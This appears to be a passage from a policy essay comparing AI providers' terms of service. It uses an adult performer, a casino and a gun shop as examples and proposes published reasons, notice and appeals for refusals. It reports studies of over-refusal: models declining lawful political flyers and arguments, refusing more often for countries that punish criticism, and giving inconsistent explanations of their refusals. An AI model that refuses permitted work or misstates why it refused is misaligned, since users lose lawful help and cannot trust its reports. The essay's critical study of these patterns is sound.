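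Restricting lawful expression doesn't by itself make terms of service bad speech rules, since every newspaper editor turns down lawful writing. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank based at Vanderbilt University, applied a stricter test from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The treaty lets a state restrict speech only through a clear law that is necessary for one of several listed purposes, such as protecting other people's rights or public health. It doesn't bind companies, so the think tank used it as a benchmark. Seven of the eight companies it examined had rules on hate speech, and none of the seven stated the purpose of those rules.

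A ban on explicit captions could pass the purpose test, because the treaty's list includes public morals. Necessity would be harder to show, since the provider would have to explain why protecting morals requires it to refuse a verified adult writing about herself for paying subscribers.

### How alike the rules are

Klyman measured how often two developers' policies matched across the 127 categories, counting a match when both had a ban or when neither did. He compared Anthropic's policy with those of six other developers whose models Amazon's cloud service offered, and it matched each one on fewer than 60 percent of the categories. Anthropic had 69 bans, OpenAI had 46, and the Technology Innovation Institute, in the United Arab Emirates, had 6.

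This measure can overstate or understate how similar two policies are. Two policies with ten bans each and none in common would match on 107 of the 127 categories, or 84 percent. A policy with seven broad bans, all of which Anthropic also had, would match Anthropic's on only 51 percent, even if the seven forbade nearly as much. The survey therefore shows that the documents differed, but not how much freedom each provider's users had.

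Developers' policies on sexual content differed enough to matter to the performer. Some, including DeepSeek, broadly banned certain types of sexual content, while Meta and Mistral prohibited only content related to prostitution or sexual violence.

In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared newer terms, collected from five providers in November 2025. They started with Anthropic's terms because these were the most detailed. They then checked the other four companies' terms against them clause by clause and grouped the results into 15 categories. Part of their comparison appears below, with totals counted from their full table.

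| Category in the terms | Anthropic | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sexually explicit content | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weapons development | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Misinformation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Total out of 15 | 15 | 13 | 8 | 10 | 7 |

Only four of the 15 categories appear in all five companies' terms: illegal activities, child safety, violence or hateful behavior, and abuse of the provider's own service. The companies therefore agreed mostly on crime and on protecting themselves. Anthropic got a perfect score partly because the categories came from its own terms and OpenAI's. None of the categories is about gambling, so the comparison can't show how the companies differ on the issue that matters most to the casino.

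The comparison leaves out the Model Spec, so it also makes OpenAI look more permissive toward the performer than it is. With the Model Spec's rule on erotica included, four of the five companies restricted explicit writing. The fifth was xAI. Only weeks before Grok's users began producing large numbers of intimate images of adults without their consent, xAI had no clause specifically about such images.

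Tests of the models show further differences. The think tank's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (February 2024) assessed six AI systems. It found that most chatbots refused more than 40 percent of the prompts and would often write for one side of an argument but not the other, as quoted by the Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog.

For its 2025 assessment, The Future of Free Speech sent each of eight models 64 lawful but controversial prompts on subjects such as transgender athletes and the war in Ukraine. It asked for the arguments behind a position in 24 prompts and for a Facebook post promoting one in the other 40. Grok 4 answered every prompt, while Google's model answered 91 percent, OpenAI's 80 percent, Anthropic's 73 percent and Alibaba's 53 percent. In 2024, Anthropic's rate was 36 percent and Google's was 46 percent.

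Users can find out what people say about a subject more easily than they can get help saying it. Anthropic's model supplied all the requested arguments but only 58 percent of the requested posts. OpenAI's exception for translating or correcting explicit text follows a similar pattern.

The researchers tried each prompt once, in English, on models that the companies have since replaced. They also scored the companies on 27 questions, and Grok came first with 65 percent of the points. xAI did best on terms and policies, where it had no rules on hate speech or disinformation. The ranking rewards openness and gives no points for protecting the people in Grok's fake nudes, so a high score doesn't prove that a company's rules are good.

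The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* describes a larger test. The board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content on its social networks, queried ten models in March 2026 and classified 13,524 answers. Some prompts asked for protest flyers and satirical poems about governments and leaders. The models refused 14 percent of these requests about places that tolerate this kind of criticism, such as Chile and Japan, and 34 percent of those about countries that punish it, such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia. The board sent its requests from Australia, where the Thai and Saudi laws don't apply.

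Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against the king of Thailand, citing the Thai law against insulting the monarchy. Calvet-Bademunt points out in *How Governments Worldwide Are Shaping What AI Can Say About Politics* that many technology companies apply the same policies worldwide. If a company trains its models to respect one country's censorship, this may affect speakers everywhere, and it becomes hard to tell a private rule from a state's. The board couldn't determine whether any company had done this or the models had picked up the pattern from their training data.

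Individual models differed more than these averages suggest. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the flyers and poems. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59 percent of those about the restrictive countries, and Gemini 3 Pro refused 30 percent. Both Gemini models come from Google and presumably fall under the same usage policy, so the written terms can't explain the gap between them.

Neither organization tested sexual requests. Their results suggest there is no common rule for politics, because a person can usually get the flyer from another model if one refuses. The rules on explicit writing are much more alike, though xAI is an exception.

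### Fewer choices than products

The casino and the gun shop can switch providers, and the performer can run a small open-weight model, so the terms don't determine what any of them can do with AI. They come closer to determining it for a performer who can't set up a model and depends on the leading apps and the products built on them.

The performer has fewer choices than there are of those products. According to the Oversight Board, restrictions in an underlying model can carry over to every product that uses it, and the companies building those products may struggle to override them. If ten caption-writing apps run on two models, she has two options. Cloud companies could narrow her choices further. Klyman points out that a cloud company wanting one policy for all the models it offers would have to adopt the strictest developer's rule in each category.

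Klyman also describes two harms of refusing to serve sex workers that counting alternatives doesn't capture. A chatbot that answered clients could spare sex workers some harassment, because they would read fewer messages themselves. And if performers can't make AI images of themselves, most AI images of them may come from people who never asked their permission. The second harm is speculative, but it is a reason to look at who still makes sexual images after the careful companies refuse.

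### Whom the rule writers answer to

Klyman found that developers write their policies without input from users or outside partners. Large companies may negotiate looser terms, but individuals can't. Providers also find ways to serve markets they want. Davidson and colleagues note that OpenAI's terms said its services were not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, yet the company launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Anthropic's terms treat healthcare as high-risk, and the company announced Claude for Healthcare the same month. Hospitals are valuable customers, and few investors would be embarrassed by them.

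The providers do answer to some groups. OpenAI shelved adult mode after its investors, advisers and staff all objected, and xAI changed Grok after governments opened investigations. But OpenAI did not have to satisfy the performer. The women in Grok's images also had no say in xAI's original rules, so better accountability would not always mean looser rules.

Some developers have tried consulting the public. Klyman describes a survey that asked Americans how language models should behave. Researchers used the results to adjust one of Anthropic's models. This is more democratic than letting a few executives decide, but it probably wouldn't help the performer, because much of the public disapproves of her industry. A right to hear the reasons for a refusal and contest it would protect her better.

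*Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (Grimm, 2026) evaluates three companies' penalties by whether they respect a user's voice, agency and dignity, and whether the company is neutral and trustworthy. In July 2022, Grimm asked OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 for a picture of "the crucified pope" in the style of the painter Francis Bacon. The system replied that the request might violate OpenAI's content policy and that further violations might lead to automatic suspension, but it did not identify the rule. The policy at the time banned images that were "not G-rated" and listed eleven categories of forbidden content, including politics and health.

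Grimm counts nine injustices in this episode and compares account suspension to banishment to a penal colony. That comparison is overblown for the loss of an image generator, and Grimm concedes that the stakes are relatively low. The paper is also one person's account of a policy that OpenAI has since replaced. But it is fair to complain about any system that threatens a penalty without giving a reason. An artist who doesn't know whether the problem was the pope, the crucifixion or the painter can only guess what to change, and each wrong guess might bring suspension closer.

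### A press, a publisher or a hired writer

Defenders of the providers reply that these companies have speech interests too. The Cato Institute makes this argument for social media, warning that regulation could limit a company's right to curate its platform. US courts have been sympathetic in the cases on compelled speech and content moderation. In *Free Speech Versus the First Amendment*, Balkin (2023) predicts that when companies' speech interests conflict with their users', the First Amendment will mostly benefit the companies, even against rules designed to protect users' speech. Even if he is right, whether a provider has a strong interest in a particular caption still depends on what kind of thing a writing tool is.

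If a model is like a printing press, its maker has almost no interest in what customers print. Nobody blames a photocopier's manufacturer for a pornographic flyer, and a photocopier that refused to copy certain words would seem defective. This comparison works best for open-weight models, because customers can run them on their own machines. A hosted model is more like a machine kept on its owner's premises, and owners of such machines do set rules for their use. Klyman's closest analogy is the 3D printer in a public library. Some libraries forbid patrons to print untraceable guns, sex toys or swastikas, though a patron can buy a printer and make them at home.

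If a provider is like a publisher, it may choose what appears under its name, and it should answer for what it chose. OpenAI resembles a publisher when it selects products for ChatGPT's shopping feature, but not when ChatGPT drafts a caption for a performer. The draft goes only to her, she decides whether to post it, and her subscribers read it as hers.

The closest comparison for the caption is a ghostwriter, who also produces words for a client to publish. One ghostwriter's refusal affects only a few clients, because thousands of other ghostwriters decide for themselves. But a rule OpenAI writes on erotica applies to every copy of its model at once, as if one agency employed a large share of the world's ghostwriters and told them all to decline.

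Whether a model is more like a printing press or a hired writer can therefore depend on the request. When it corrects the spelling in the performer's own caption, it is close to a press, and refusing would be hard to justify. If it is asked to write the caption from scratch, it is a hired writer, and the provider has a real claim to decline, though that claim weakens as the other large providers adopt the same rule.

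The ghostwriter comparison also helps explain why a duty to produce speech is more burdensome than a duty to carry it. A telephone company meets a duty to carry when the call goes through. A provider that had to write captions could comply with dull ones, and a regulator would then have to judge whether they were good enough. The provider might also need to train its model on explicit text. But the provider may have created part of this burden itself. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, an earlier model, said the company removed some erotic content from the training data and then trained the model to refuse certain requests. Requiring a provider to stop blocking what its model can already write would be much less burdensome than requiring it to train the model to write something new.

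Even critics of the providers' refusals are wary of letting governments decide what models must write. The Future of Free Speech told the FTC in July 2026 that the agency's proposed policy on "suppression of accuracy in AI systems" would violate the First Amendment.

### Reasons, notice and appeal

In his 2018 article, Balkin argued that governments should not treat social networks and search engines as common carriers, but should require them to give users due process. Applied to AI, this would let OpenAI refuse the casino's chatbot but require it to explain the refusal and hear the casino's objections.

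Publishing the reason for each ban is the easiest step, and providers could do it immediately. A provider that bans explicit captions could say whether it is protecting performers, its reputation or its employees. Outsiders could then check whether the ban fits the reason. If OpenAI said it banned betting chatbots because of addiction, a casino could ask for permission to run one that stops taking bets when the gambler reaches a limit they set.

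Notice means telling a particular user which rule caused a refusal. The Oversight Board recommends telling users whether the cause was the law, company policy or government pressure. The model's own explanation isn't reliable. In the board's test, some models' refusals cited general policies against criticizing named leaders, but the same models wrote critical flyers about other leaders. The provider should therefore base the notice on its records of which filter or rule applied. That works when a separate filter blocks an answer. When the refusal results from the model's training, the provider may not know the cause either, and should say so in the notice.

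A clear reason isn't enough if the appeal is a formality. Grimm found Twitter better than OpenAI at giving reasons. When Twitter locked Grimm's account in October 2021 over a tweet looking forward to oil executives facing capital punishment, it identified the exact rule. But the appeal form seemed to allow no more characters than a tweet, and the rejection was a form email with its blanks left empty. A second appeal got no answer in three weeks. Pinterest also gave its reason when it removed five images from Grimm's fetish-themed collection, but it showed only blurred copies, some unrecognizable, through links that expired after seven days.

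The volume of decisions limits how much review a company can offer. By Grimm's count from a European Union database, online platforms reported about 500 million moderation decisions a month in the second half of 2025, including more than 10 million account terminations. An AI provider can't have a person review every declined caption. It could reserve human review for closed accounts and for businesses that keep getting the same refusal, since those decisions hurt customers the most.

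In 2024, appeals were far from standard. Klyman cites transparency reports from 14 developers. Eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they gave reasons for enforcement. OpenAI now promises to reverse a penalty if an appeal succeeds, but it warns that misusing the complaints process, for example by submitting "manifestly unfounded notices", may lead to action. A performer who isn't sure what she did wrong might reasonably worry that a weak appeal would make things worse.

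Refusal data would show whether the rules affect some trades more than others only if providers broke the figures down. Suppose a provider receives a million requests from businesses in a month, 5,000 of them from adult performers. It refuses 3,000 of the performers' requests and 2,000 of the rest. The overall refusal rate is only 0.5 percent, but the rate is 60 percent for performers and 0.2 percent for everyone else. A provider often doesn't know a customer's trade, but it could report refusals by rule and by subject, along with how many appeals succeeded. Publishing these figures wouldn't reveal how to get around the filter.

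### Looser rules for developers than for the app

Explaining refusals and allowing appeals would not get the performer a caption unless the rule against it changed. A provider could relax that rule for businesses that use its developer interface and keep it in the consumer app, where its name is on the screen and many users are teenagers. It can ask a business for identification and a contract more easily than it can question everyone who opens a chat window.

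Providers show little sign of doing this now. OpenAI's erotica rule overrides anything a developer writes. The Future of Free Speech sent each model 12 political prompts through both the developer interface and the chat app, and found no significant difference in refusals. That test was too small to detect a modest gap, and it didn't include sexual content.

Davidson and colleagues want providers to adopt a standard "Research Use" addendum, extra terms that would permit genuine research on sensitive subjects under ethical oversight. A similar addendum for adult businesses could permit explicit text for customers who prove their age and identity, while still forbidding sexual images of real people. The developer of a caption-writing app would also know what they could build before spending money on it.

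The main objection is that the provider would depend on developers to check their users' ages. At first, the provider could limit the addendum to drafts that only the verified customer reads. The performer's captions would qualify immediately, but an erotic chatbot open to strangers would have to wait until the provider had tested the chatbot's age checks.
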